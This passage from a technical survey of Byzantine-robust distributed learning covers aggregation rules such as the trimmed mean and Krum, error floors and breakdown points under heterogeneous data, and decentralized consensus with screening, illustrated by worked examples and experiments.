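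With d parameters, the same argument applies to each coordinate, and the total error is at most √d · ε. The factor √d is hard to avoid for rules that treat coordinates separately. Cambus and colleagues prove that if there are at least d times as many honest nodes as Byzantine ones, no rule whose output always stays within the honest range in every coordinate can guarantee an error below √d times the radius of their ball. Cambus and Melnyk's comparison bounds the error of the trimmed mean by 2√d times the radius. It bounds the error of *minimum-diameter averaging*, which averages the n − f vectors that lie closest together, by 3.8 times the radius for any d, but this rule requires f < n/4 and a search through all groups of n − f vectors.

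### Simulations

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya tested both filters on a small linear regression with six nodes and two parameters. Each node held a single noisy measurement of a combination of the parameters, whose true values were both 1. Without the noise, any four nodes would have determined the parameters. Node 1 was Byzantine. In one attack it reversed its true gradient, and in the other it sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in each coordinate. After 500 rounds, the distances from the honest minimiser were:

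| Attack | Dropping the longest gradient | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | 0.0239 | 0.0167 |
| Random vectors | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |

The random vectors were usually far longer than the honest gradients, so dropping the longest gradient removed them almost every time. The reversed gradients had ordinary lengths and did more damage. Even so, the errors were small compared with the effect of noise, which put the honest minimiser 0.08 away from the true parameters.

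Liu, Gupta and Vaidya point out that all four errors are below ε, which they calculate as 0.0890. Their ε is this large because the calculation includes node 1's true measurement, which was unusually noisy and which the server never received. Calculated from the five honest nodes alone, ε is about 0.021, slightly less than the error of 0.0239.

Their theorem on dropping gradients doesn't cover this experiment either. With μ/γ about 2.8, α is about −0.10, and the theorem would apply with one Byzantine node only if there were at least seven nodes in total. The filter still worked against two simple attacks, but that doesn't show how it would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

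In their second set of experiments, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya trained LeNet, a small neural network with 431,080 parameters, to classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They split the 60,000 training images of each dataset at random among ten nodes, three of them Byzantine. The Byzantine nodes either reversed their gradients or trained on false labels, with each label y changed to 9 − y. The baseline was a run with only the seven honest nodes.

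After 1,000 rounds, the loss with either filter was close to that of the comparison run, and the accuracy was closer still. The gap was wider than in the regression. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya suggest this could be due to a larger ε and a larger share of Byzantine nodes. With false labels, the trimmed mean's loss did not settle. They consider this consistent with their theory, which only guarantees that the model ends up in a region around the minimiser.

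These experiments cover an easy case, because a random split gives all nodes similar data and so makes the honest losses nearly redundant. The results also can't confirm the error bounds, because the network's loss is not convex and ε, μ and γ are hard to calculate for it.

### Guarantees on the loss instead of the distance

A server could also aim for a low loss instead of a model close to the honest minimiser. Gupta and Vaidya use this idea for losses that have no redundancy. They call an algorithm *(u, f)-weakly resilient* if, after leaving out at most u honest nodes, the total loss of the rest at its output is no higher than the minimum total loss of all the honest nodes. With u = 0, the output must be an exact honest minimiser.

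If the losses are never negative and f < n/2, a server can achieve u = f by using Gupta and Vaidya's earlier search for the group of n − f nodes with the lowest total loss, even without shifting the losses first. This works because the chosen group's total is no higher than that of any group of n − f honest nodes. That total is no higher than the lowest total of all the honest nodes, because adding non-negative losses can't lower it. The Byzantine losses in the chosen group are not negative either, so leaving them out can't raise its total. The losses don't have to be convex.

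If node 5 in the running example claims a mean of 9, the group with the lowest total loss is nodes 2 to 5, and the output is 7.25. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 have a total loss of 2.84 there, well below 5, the lowest total for all four honest nodes. The guarantee holds, but it does not cover node 1, whose loss is 5.28. The output is 1.25 from the honest minimiser, almost twice the trimmed mean's largest error.

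The guarantee is weaker when the losses can't reach zero. A node with noisy data has a high loss at every model, which raises the limit without making the output any better and makes the node less likely to be in the winning group. Gupta and Vaidya address this by subtracting each loss's own minimum, as in the earlier search. This lowers the limit by the minimum losses of the nodes that the guarantee leaves out.

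Some guarantees require the honest nodes' total loss to be within ε of its minimum, or each coordinate of its gradient to be at most ε. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya object that both conditions depend on how the losses are scaled. In the running example, the output 6.67 is 0.67 from the honest minimiser. At that output, the average honest gradient is 0.67 and the average honest loss is 0.22 above its minimum. Multiplying all the losses by 100 leaves the minimiser and the distance unchanged, but raises the gradient to 67 and the excess loss to 22. Weak resilience doesn't have this problem, because both sides of its inequality grow by the same factor.

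Distance from the minimiser is also an imperfect measure of error, because it depends on the units of the parameters and can be large even when the loss is close to its minimum. If the loss is 0.001 · w², a model at distance 10 from the minimiser has a loss of only 0.1. A bound on the loss or the gradient is often more useful for a neural network, which has many minimisers and whose users care about its predictions. Most bounds for data that differ between nodes are of this kind.

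## The error that remains when honest nodes hold different data

Machine-learning papers usually bound either the *excess loss*, which is the honest nodes' average loss at the output minus the lowest possible value of that average, or the squared length of the honest nodes' average gradient at the output. Both are zero at the honest minimiser.

For a convex loss, any point where the gradient is zero is a minimiser. A neural network's loss is not convex, and its gradient is also zero at poor local minima and at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. A bound on the gradient therefore does not guarantee that the model is near a global minimiser. This limitation also applies to training without Byzantine nodes.

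Many analyses also cover an intermediate case, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*. It requires that, for some μ > 0, the squared gradient norm at every model is at least 2μ times the excess loss. A small gradient therefore implies a nearly minimal loss. Every loss whose curvature is at least μ satisfies the condition, and so does least-squares regression, even when many models fit the data equally well.

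### Measuring how much honest nodes differ

Write gᵢ for the gradient of honest node i's local risk at a model w, and ḡ for the average of these gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure heterogeneity by *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*, a condition that must hold at every w:

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖², where the sum runs over the honest nodes.

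The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. G bounds this variance at the honest minimiser, where ḡ is zero, and B bounds how fast it can grow as the model moves away. In the running example, the honest gradients differ from their average by 2, 1, −1 and −2 at every w, so G² = 2.5 and B = 0.

Earlier work mostly used G alone, which fails even for simple regressions. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which two nodes fit y = w · x to one data point each, (x, y) = (1, 0) at node 1 and (0, 1) at node 2. Their gradients are w and 0, with variance w²/4. No fixed G² bounds this variance for all w, but ‖ḡ‖² is also w²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 satisfy the condition.

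Allouah and colleagues also prove that finite constants G and B exist when the losses are convex, the curvature of each loss has an upper limit, and their average satisfies the PL condition. One valid choice sets G² to twice the average squared length of the honest gradients at the honest minimiser, and B² to 2r − 1, where r is the largest curvature of any honest loss divided by μ. These values can be larger than necessary. For the running example they are G² = 5 and B = 1.

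### How well a server can estimate the honest average

In each round, the server has to estimate ḡ from n messages, of which f may be false. An aggregation rule is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for all possible messages and every group S of n − f of them,

‖output − mean of S‖² ≤ κ · (variance of S).

The condition covers every group because any of them could be the honest one. The number κ is the rule's *robustness coefficient*. Smaller values are better, and plain averaging has no finite κ. Earlier sections used κ for a ratio of curvatures, which is written L/μ from here on.

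No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose f nodes send the number z and all the others send 0. If the nodes sending z are Byzantine, the honest messages have no variance, so the rule must output 0. But the Byzantine nodes might instead be f of those sending 0. The rule receives the same messages and still outputs 0, while the honest mean is fz/(n − f). The squared error is then f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest messages.

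Allouah and colleagues wrote that they knew of no rule that attains this limit, but the coordinate-wise trimmed mean does. The proof takes two steps for each coordinate:

1. As in the earlier argument for squared losses, the trimmed mean always lies between the average of the n − 2f smallest honest values and the average of the n − 2f largest.
2. If n − 2f honest values exceed the honest mean by δ on average, the other f fall short of it by δ(n − 2f)/f on average. The variance is then at least δ²(n − 2f)/f, so δ² is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

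Adding up the coordinates gives κ = f/(n − 2f) for a model of any size, because the variance is also a sum over coordinates and so already includes the effect of the number of parameters. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, note that the definition hides this dependence on the dimension, and that other averaging rules can keep the error from growing with it.

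The coefficients in the literature are larger than those from the direct calculation. The table compares the direct calculation with the coefficients proved in earlier work, as listed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025). The last column relates to the condition κB² < 1, which appears in the next subsection. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages.

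| Rule | Proven κ | κ for n = 20, f = 2 | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, direct calculation | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean, earlier proof | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 0.20 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.75 | 0.15 |

For the medians and Krum, the proven κ stays above 4 even with one Byzantine node among a thousand. *Nearest-neighbour mixing* lowers it. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it. Combined with Krum, this gives a κ of at most 56f/(n − 2f), or about 0.06 in the same case. Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the messages that Krum ranks highest. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper, gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and also studies the smallest valid κ for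 a given rule.

### The floor of robust gradient descent

Suppose the server takes a step of size 1/L against its estimate ĝ, where L limits how fast ḡ can change as the model moves. The honest nodes' average loss then changes by at most

(1/2L) · (‖ĝ − ḡ‖² − ‖ḡ‖²).

By the two definitions, the estimation error ‖ĝ − ḡ‖² is at most κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖². The loss is therefore certain to fall as long as

‖ḡ‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²),

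provided that κB² < 1. Below this level, the attack can cancel the progress of every step. This is the error floor.

Allouah and colleagues prove that the average of ‖ḡ‖² over T rounds is at most this floor plus a term proportional to 1/T. Under the PL condition, the excess loss is at most the floor divided by 2μ, plus a term that shrinks exponentially. Both rates contain the factor 1 − κB², so training can slow down when the honest nodes differ a lot. Whether any algorithm can avoid this slowdown is an open question.

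With the trimmed mean's coefficient, the floor is fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). For 20 nodes, two of them Byzantine, and B = 1, the floor is about 0.14G². It rises to 3G² with six Byzantine nodes, and with seven there is no guarantee.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee less

The four clinics show this for B = 0. The honest minimiser is −1/3 if clinic 4 is Byzantine and 1/3 if clinic 1 is. The best output is 0, where the squared gradient of the honest loss is 1/9 in both cases. The variance of the honest gradients is 2/9 in both cases and f/(n − 2f) is 1/2, so the formula gives their product, which is also 1/9.

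For B > 0, the losses need different curvatures. Take 20 nodes with f = 2 and these losses:

- Nodes 1 and 2 have 8(w − 9)².
- Nodes 3 to 18 have 3.5w².
- Nodes 19 and 20 have 8(w + 9)².

If nodes 19 and 20 are Byzantine, the average honest gradient is 8(w − 2), so the honest minimiser is 2. If nodes 1 and 2 are Byzantine, the honest minimiser is −2. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its output is at least 2 away from the honest minimiser in one of them, and the squared average honest gradient there is at least (8 · 2)² = 256.

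In the first case, the variance of the honest gradients is 8(w − 16)², which is at most 1,792 + 64(w − 2)² because the difference between the two is 56w². The condition therefore holds with G² = 1,792 and B = 1, and by symmetry it also holds in the second case. The unavoidable squared gradient, 256, is exactly G²/7, which is the trimmed mean's floor of 0.14G².

Allouah and colleagues prove the general result. Any algorithm, whatever the nodes exchange, must allow an excess loss of at least

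(1/8μ) · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f),

and a squared gradient of at least 1/4 · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). For the 20 nodes this second limit is 0.036G², a quarter of the value in the example. Their proof gives the last f nodes a minimiser at 0 instead of −9, which halves the distance between the two possible answers and so divides the squared error by four. With the symmetric losses the constants become 1/(2μ) and 1, the same as in the guarantee for the trimmed mean. The floor is therefore exact for worst-case data.

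Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had already proved a limit of order (f/n) · G² for the case B = 0 in their work on bucketing, published at a conference in 2022. They used losses with different minimisers and equal curvature, as in the clinic example. The gradients of such losses differ by the same amount everywhere, so these losses cannot show the effect of B.

### The breakdown point

The formula's denominator reaches zero when f/n = 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any error bound when f/n is at or above this value. This breakdown point is one half when B = 0, as in the earlier guarantees, and falls as the heterogeneity parameter B grows.

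For example, ten hospitals estimate how many days patients take to recover from a rare disease, and two of the hospitals are Byzantine. Two honest hospitals have treated the disease and found a mean recovery time of 4 days. The other six honest hospitals have never seen a case, so their loss is the same for every w and their gradient is always 0. The two Byzantine hospitals claim a mean of 1,004 days.

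Eight of the ten hospitals are honest, but only four have anything to report, and two of those are lying. Any answer is at least 500 days off in one of the two possible cases, depending on which pair is honest, and the liars could increase this error by claiming a larger number. Two of the honest gradients are w − 4 and the other six are 0. Their variance is three times the square of their average, so G = 0 and B² = 3. The breakdown point is therefore 1/5, which is two hospitals in ten.

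If a third honest hospital had treated the disease and also found a mean of 4, B² would fall to 5/3 and the breakdown point would rise to 3/11. Because G = 0, the error floor would be zero, and gradient descent with the trimmed mean would find the exact answer. The same holds for large models that fit all the honest data, as long as κB² < 1.

With the conservative value B² = 2r − 1, the breakdown point is 1/(1 + 2r), the same limit that Gupta and Vaidya assumed in 2019 for gradient clipping. The lower bound shows that a condition of this kind is necessary in the worst case, although such limits had looked like artefacts of particular proofs.

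To look for the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the MNIST digits with ten honest nodes, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine nodes that reversed the sign of their gradients. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the nodes were Byzantine, although the older theory allowed for up to half. The experiment does not locate the breakdown point of the problem itself, since another algorithm might have tolerated more Byzantine nodes.

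A second experiment compared the measured error with the paper's upper bound under four attacks, using least-squares regression with 20 honest nodes. The two grew similarly as the number of Byzantine nodes increased. When more than a quarter of the nodes were Byzantine, however, the bound was larger than the loss before training, so it gave no useful guarantee.

### When only κ is known

The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues applies to all algorithms, but it leaves a gap for rules whose κ is larger than f/(n − 2f). Ruan and colleagues close this gap by constructing, for any κ and B with κB² < 1, an aggregation rule and a set of losses for which robust gradient descent ends with a squared gradient norm of order κG²/(1 − κB²).

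If the rule's error is always as large as its coefficient κ allows and always points in the same direction, training stalls where the error equals the gradient, that is, where ‖ḡ‖² = κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖². Solving for ‖ḡ‖² gives the floor.

The result means that nobody can improve the analysis by using κ alone. A rule can still perform better than its published κ suggests. For the 20 nodes with B = 1, the trimmed mean's earlier coefficient of 0.84 gives a floor of 5.4G², about 38 times the rule's true worst case.

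Ruan and colleagues tested the formula in a one-parameter problem with κ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, using an artificial rule with exactly the permitted error. The final error rose with B² in each case. A larger κ raised the error and reduced the range of B² that the algorithm could handle. The formula puts the upper limits on B² at 20, 10 and 5 respectively.

### Faster training, same floor

The analysis of robust gradient descent uses nothing about Byzantine nodes except the inequality ‖ĝ − ḡ‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖². Gaucher and colleagues therefore treat robust training as ordinary optimisation with *inexact gradients*, which have an absolute error of κG² and a relative error of κB². They show that a general theorem from 2020 on such gradients already gives the optimal error floor, up to a constant factor.

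This also makes it easier to analyse faster methods. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. *Accelerated* methods, which use information from earlier steps, need a number proportional to √(L/μ). If the ratio is 100, they need roughly a tenth as many rounds.

Gaucher and colleagues give an accelerated method whose floor is of order κG²/μ, the same as for gradient descent, while also allowing a relative error. Older analyses of accelerated methods had a floor √(L/μ) times higher, which a 2013 result had suggested was inevitable. No method can improve on the order κG²/μ in the worst case, since the lower bound applies to all algorithms, however many rounds they run.

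Acceleration reduces the fraction of Byzantine nodes that the guarantee covers. Gradient descent only needs κB² < 1, but the accelerated method needs κB² to be below roughly √(μ/L). When L/μ = 100 and B takes its worst-case value, the tolerable fraction is, up to constant factors, 1/100 for gradient descent and 1/1,000 for the accelerated method. Whether a better accelerated method could close this gap is unknown.

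Training can also speed up when the server has a small dataset of its own or trusts one node, because either gives it an approximation of the honest loss that is easy to evaluate. The server does much of the optimisation on this approximation and uses the nodes' gradients to correct it. The method PIGS takes a number of rounds proportional to Δ/μ, where Δ bounds the difference in curvature between the approximation and the honest loss. If the approximation comes from m samples from the same distribution as the honest data, Δ is typically about L/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

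Gaucher and colleagues compared the methods on logistic regression for MNIST, with 40 honest nodes and one Byzantine node. The attack, *A Little Is Enough*, sends vectors that differ from the honest average by little enough to stay within the honest nodes' spread. Gradient descent was much slower than the other methods, and the loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. In further runs, the final error rose with heterogeneity and with the share of Byzantine nodes. PIGS and gradient descent were about equally robust, and more so than the accelerated methods.

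### A second floor from gradient noise

So far each honest node has sent the exact gradient of its local risk. In practice, a node computes its gradient on a random batch of samples, which adds noise. Let σ² be an upper limit on the expected squared length of this noise. Ruan and colleagues show that robust stochastic gradient descent then has a floor of order

κG²/(1 − κB²) + κσ²/(1 − κB²).

Without Byzantine nodes, plain averaging and shrinking steps remove the effect of noise, because the errors point in random directions and cancel over time. A Byzantine node can prevent this by sending a value at the lower edge of the honest values in every round, which keeps the server's estimate slightly too low. Smaller steps do not help, because they reduce the honest nodes' influence as much as the attacker's.

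The node can reduce the noise before sending anything. With *local momentum*, it sends a running average,

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · (new gradient),

with β between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model barely moves, β = 0.9 cuts its variance to 1/19. Ruan and colleagues move β closer to 1 as the steps get smaller, so each node averages over more and more rounds. The noise term then disappears from the floor, although the convergence rate stays the same.

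The heterogeneity term remains because it comes from differences between the honest nodes' data, not from chance. A hospital with unusual patients has an unusual gradient in every round, and averaging over time only gives a more accurate estimate of that gradient. *Variance reduction*, which corrects each noisy gradient with information from earlier ones, has the same limitation. Allouah and colleagues note that it protects against Byzantine nodes when all honest data come from one distribution, but helps little otherwise.

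Momentum works because it links a node's messages across rounds. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that any robust method that ignores which node sent which message has an error of order (f/n) · σ². If the server does not track senders from one round to the next, it cannot average out an individual node's noise.

Ruan and colleagues separated the two floors in experiments on MNIST with 17 nodes and a small neural network. They varied the mix of digits at each node and the batch size, and compared four robust rules with plain averaging over the honest nodes:

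| Setting | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very different data, batches of 64 | none | a clear gap to plain averaging, with or without momentum |
| Similar data, batches of 1 | none | a large gap without momentum, almost none with it |
| Very different data, batches of 1 | four Byzantine nodes, three kinds of attack | momentum narrows the gap but does not close it |

The attacks were flipped labels, reversed gradients and A Little Is Enough. A harder test trained ResNet-20 to classify CIFAR-10 images, using batches of four. Again, momentum helped under every attack, but a gap remained.

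### What protection costs when nobody attacks

The first two rows of that table show a loss of accuracy without any Byzantine node. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves more generally that, when all nodes are honest, the worst-case error of a robust rule rises with the number of Byzantine nodes it can tolerate. The paper also proves that gradient descent with such rules has the same problem, both for non-convex losses and for losses that satisfy the PL condition.

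Suppose the designer allows for f Byzantine nodes but the actual number is φ, which is at most f. If f nodes send z and the others send 0, the rule has to output 0, in case the f nodes are Byzantine. If they are honest, the rule has ignored them for nothing. As before, comparing the squared error with the variance of the honest messages gives a lower limit, which Chen and colleagues prove for all φ ≤ f:

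κ ≥ f/(n − φ − f).

They also show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. The trimmed mean attains it exactly, by the same argument as before. For 20 nodes, its coefficients are:

| Byzantine nodes allowed for (f) | κ if there are none | κ if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

When B = 0, the error floor is κG². Protecting against two Byzantine nodes therefore gives a worst-case error of 0.11G² when there are none, almost as large as the 0.125G² when there are two.

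Allowing for six Byzantine nodes when only two are expected quadruples the error floor. Allowing for too few is much worse. If f = 1 and two nodes send huge values, the trimmed mean drops only one of those values, and the other can move the model anywhere. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend setting f as close as possible to the true number of Byzantine nodes, but never below it.

If the designer can rule out fully Byzantine behaviour, plain averaging may be the better choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) shows that, under data poisoning with false labels, the plain mean has a smaller worst-case error than the leading robust rules when the honest nodes' data differ enough.

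False labels can distort a gradient only by a limited amount. If a poisoned node's gradient is at most a distance A from the honest average, f such nodes among n shift the plain mean by at most (f/n) · A. For two poisoned nodes among 20, the squared error is at most 0.01A², while the trimmed mean's worst case with B = 0 is 0.125G². By these bounds, plain averaging is safer when A is less than about 3.5G. A fully Byzantine node, however, can make A arbitrarily large.

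## Agreement among honest nodes without a server

A server keeps a single model, so the bounds so far concern one output. Without a server, each node keeps its own copy, and an attacker can also try to leave the honest nodes with different models. The problem is therefore to minimise the average of Rⱼ(wⱼ) over the honest nodes j, subject to all the wⱼ being equal. Without this constraint, each node would just fit its own data.

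Small disagreements matter little when the loss is convex, because the average of two good models is also good. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, whose losses are generally nonconvex. For example, the nonconvex loss (w² − 1)² is 0 at −1 and at 1, but 1 at their midpoint. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, add that a gradient computed at one node's model may be irrelevant to a node whose model is very different.

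Plain averaging doesn't guarantee that honest nodes agree when some nodes are Byzantine. Yang and colleagues showed that one Byzantine node that keeps sending the same value brings the honest nodes to that value, and that a second one sending a different value can stop them from agreeing. Suppose five nodes are in a line. The two end nodes are Byzantine and always send 0 and 100, and each of the three honest nodes between them repeatedly averages its own value with its two neighbours' values. The honest nodes settle at 25, 50 and 75.

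If all five nodes were neighbours and each sent the same number to all the others, the honest nodes would settle on 50, because they would average the same five numbers. A single Byzantine node can prevent this agreement by sending 0 to one neighbour and 100 to another.

### One screening step

Robust methods *screen* the neighbours' models before averaging them. ByRDiE, the method of Yang and Bajwa, and BRIDGE-T, a variant of the method of Fang and colleagues, both use a trimmed mean. For each parameter, an honest node j does the following:

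1. It receives the current values of its neighbours. Call the number of neighbours Nⱼ.
2. It drops the f largest and the f smallest of these values, but never its own.
3. It averages the remaining Nⱼ − 2f values with its own, giving each a weight of 1/(Nⱼ − 2f + 1).
4. It subtracts ρ times the gradient of its own local risk, computed at its old model.

ByRDiE updates one parameter at a time, repeating the step T times before moving to the next. BRIDGE-T updates all d parameters in each round, so a node computes one gradient per round, whereas ByRDiE needs d gradients to update every parameter once.

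### Why surviving values lie between honest ones

The proof uses the same replacement as for Su and Vaidya's Algorithm 1, with models in place of slopes. If a Byzantine value survives the screening, at most f − 1 of the dropped values are Byzantine, so the f values dropped at each end include at least one honest value. The surviving value therefore lies between honest values a and c, and equals θ · a + (1 − θ) · c for some θ between 0 and 1.

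Replacing the survivor with that mixture leaves only honest values in the average, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. As before, these weights are unknown to the nodes, but the proofs only require that they exist.

Suppose all five nodes of the running example are neighbours, with f = 1, and each honest node starts at its own data mean. Their models are 4, 5, 7 and 8, and node 5 sends everyone 7.5. Node 1 receives 5, 7, 8 and 7.5, drops 5 and 8, and moves to (4 + 7 + 7.5)/3 = 6.17. The false value 7.5 equals one sixth of 5 plus five sixths of 8. The other nodes' updates work the same way (weights rounded):

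| Node | Old model | Values kept | New model | Weight of node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7, 7.5 | 6.17 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 5 | 7, 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8 | 5, 7 | 6.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | | 0.42 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.19 |

The gap between the largest and smallest honest models falls from 4 to 0.5. The gradients have no effect in this round because every honest node starts at the minimum of its own loss, where its gradient is zero. In the next round they pull the models apart again. Node 1's gradient at 6.17 is 2.17, which moves it back towards 4, and node 4's gradient at 6.67 is −1.33, which moves it towards 8. The disagreement can vanish only if the step size shrinks over time.

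### Which networks allow agreement

When some links are missing, screening can cut off information that the honest nodes need. For example, suppose six honest nodes form two triangles, each node is also linked to one node of the other triangle, and f = 1. The nodes in one triangle start at 0 and those in the other start at 10. Each node at 0 receives 0, 0 and 10, drops the 10 and one 0, and stays at 0. The nodes at 10 stay at 10 in the same way, so the two groups never agree, even though no node is Byzantine.

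Yang and Bajwa exclude such networks with a condition on *reduced graphs*. A reduced graph is what remains after deleting all Byzantine nodes with their links, and then up to f incoming links at each honest node. The links deleted at honest nodes represent honest values that screening may discard. Every reduced graph must contain a *source component* of at least f + 1 nodes, each of which can reach every other node along the remaining links.

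In the two triangles, deleting each node's link to the other triangle splits the network, so the condition fails. Four nodes that are all linked to one another meet it for f = 1. If one is Byzantine, each of the other three still receives from at least one honest node after the deletions. Following the links backwards from any of these three leads to a loop of two or three nodes, and all three can be reached from that loop. Every node has three neighbours in both networks, so the number of neighbours alone doesn't determine whether a network meets the condition.

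For a general network, checking the condition efficiently is an open problem. Even 20 fully linked nodes, two of them Byzantine, have more than 10³⁸ reduced graphs, although in that case a short argument like the one above makes it unnecessary to check them all. Fang and colleagues report that random networks often meet the condition if every node has more than 2f neighbours, but the two triangles show that this does not guarantee it.

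BRIDGE also has variants with other screening rules, which need different numbers of neighbours:

| Variant | Screening rule | Fewest neighbours | For f = 1 | For f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | trimmed mean | 2f + 1 | 3 | 21 |
| BRIDGE-M | coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum | f + 3 | 4 | 13 |
| BRIDGE-B | Krum, then trimmed mean | max(4f, 3f + 2) + 1 | 6 | 41 |

These sizes are enough for a node to carry out the rule, but they don't guarantee protection. A node with one neighbour can compute a median, but if that neighbour is Byzantine, it can move the median of the two values arbitrarily far. With only f + 3 neighbours, Krum scores each model by its distance to a single other model, so two Byzantine neighbours that send the same model get the best possible score. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only for BRIDGE-T.

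### The consensus theorem and its rate

Write Ω(t) for the list of the honest nodes' values of one parameter in round t. Because every screened update is a weighted average of honest values,

Ω(t + 1) = Y(t) · Ω(t) − ρ(t) · G(t),

where G(t) lists the local gradients and each row of the matrix Y(t) contains one node's weights, as in the table above. If the network meets the condition, the product of many successive matrices Y approaches a matrix with identical rows. After enough rounds, every node therefore holds the same weighted average of the starting values. The effect of each past gradient step spreads through the network in the same way, and the latest steps, which have not yet spread, are small.

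Yang and Bajwa's Theorem 1 states that the honest nodes' models converge to a common vector as the number of rounds grows. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for T = 1, each model's distance from this vector in round r is at most of order √d · ρ(r). With steps proportional to 1/r, the disagreement falls as √d/r, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many rounds to reach the same level. A larger T reduces the disagreement early in training but slows progress towards the minimiser for a given amount of communication. The corresponding proof for BRIDGE-T needs bounded gradients but not convex losses.

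The convergence speed guaranteed by these proofs is extremely pessimistic because it depends on the number of reduced graphs. In the five-node example, the bound on the weights does not guarantee that the disagreement will halve until after more than 10²⁰⁰ rounds, whereas the round in the table cut it by a factor of eight.

### Agreement away from the honest average

Each row of weights in the table adds up to 1, so the matrix is *row-stochastic*. If each column also added up to 1, the matrix would be *doubly stochastic*. Every honest node would then have the same total influence, and averaging would leave the mean of the honest models unchanged. Without Byzantine nodes, such weights let a connected network reach the exact average.

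Screening doesn't preserve this property. The column totals in the table run from 0.42 to 1.33, and the mean of the honest models moves from 6 to 6.46. Without gradient steps, the honest nodes eventually agree on 6.56 if node 5 keeps sending 7.5, and on 6.67 if it keeps sending 100. Yang and colleagues explain that a node may keep false values and discard true ones, so screening can only guarantee agreement on some weighted average of the honest values.

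Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, prove that disagreement and weights that are not doubly stochastic both raise the final learning error. They also show that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum can fail to produce agreement even when no node is Byzantine. All three performed poorly in an image-classification test on a random network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes.

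The paper's own rule, IOS, starts from doubly stochastic weights. A node computes the weighted average of all the models it holds, drops the one farthest from this average, and repeats this with the remaining models until it has dropped as many as the assumed number of Byzantine neighbours, never dropping its own. IOS had the highest accuracy in the test, with little disagreement between honest nodes.

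### Averaging agreement

Agreement alone is a weak guarantee. Honest nodes that always output 0 agree on any network and under any attack. The consensus theorem for ByRDiE would still hold if every node replaced its gradients with zeros and learned nothing. A useful definition must also tie the common answer to the honest nodes' inputs.

One approach, *approximate agreement*, requires outputs that are weighted averages of the honest vectors, with the same weights in every coordinate. When messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, this is possible only if n > f(d + 2), which means more than 431,082 nodes for LeNet with one Byzantine node. Screening each coordinate separately avoids this limit on n because the weights can differ between coordinates.

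El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a weaker goal, *averaging agreement*. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest input vectors. For a chosen number N, a deterministic algorithm achieves C-averaging agreement if

- the honest outputs are at most Δ/2ᴺ apart, and
- the average of the honest outputs is at most C · Δ from the average of the honest inputs.

Always outputting 0 fails the second requirement, because if all honest inputs are 5, then Δ = 0 and the outputs must average 5. In the running example Δ = 4, so agreeing on 6.67 instead of 6 gives an error of Δ/6.

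No algorithm can make C smaller than f/|H|, even if all messages arrive on time. The reason is the same as for the lower limit on κ. Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the one Byzantine node sends 0. Nodes 1 to 3 must output 0 because the node that sent 1 could be the Byzantine one, and the fourth node's output must be as close to theirs as the designer requires. The honest average is 1/4 and Δ is 1, so C must be at least 1/4, which is f/|H| here.

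If messages can take arbitrarily long, the limit doubles to 2f/|H|. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for this case:

| Algorithm | Nodes needed | C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging, repeated | 6f + 1 | about 1.5 times the limit when nearly all nodes are honest |
| Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean, repeated | 3f + 1 | 4f/√\|H\| |

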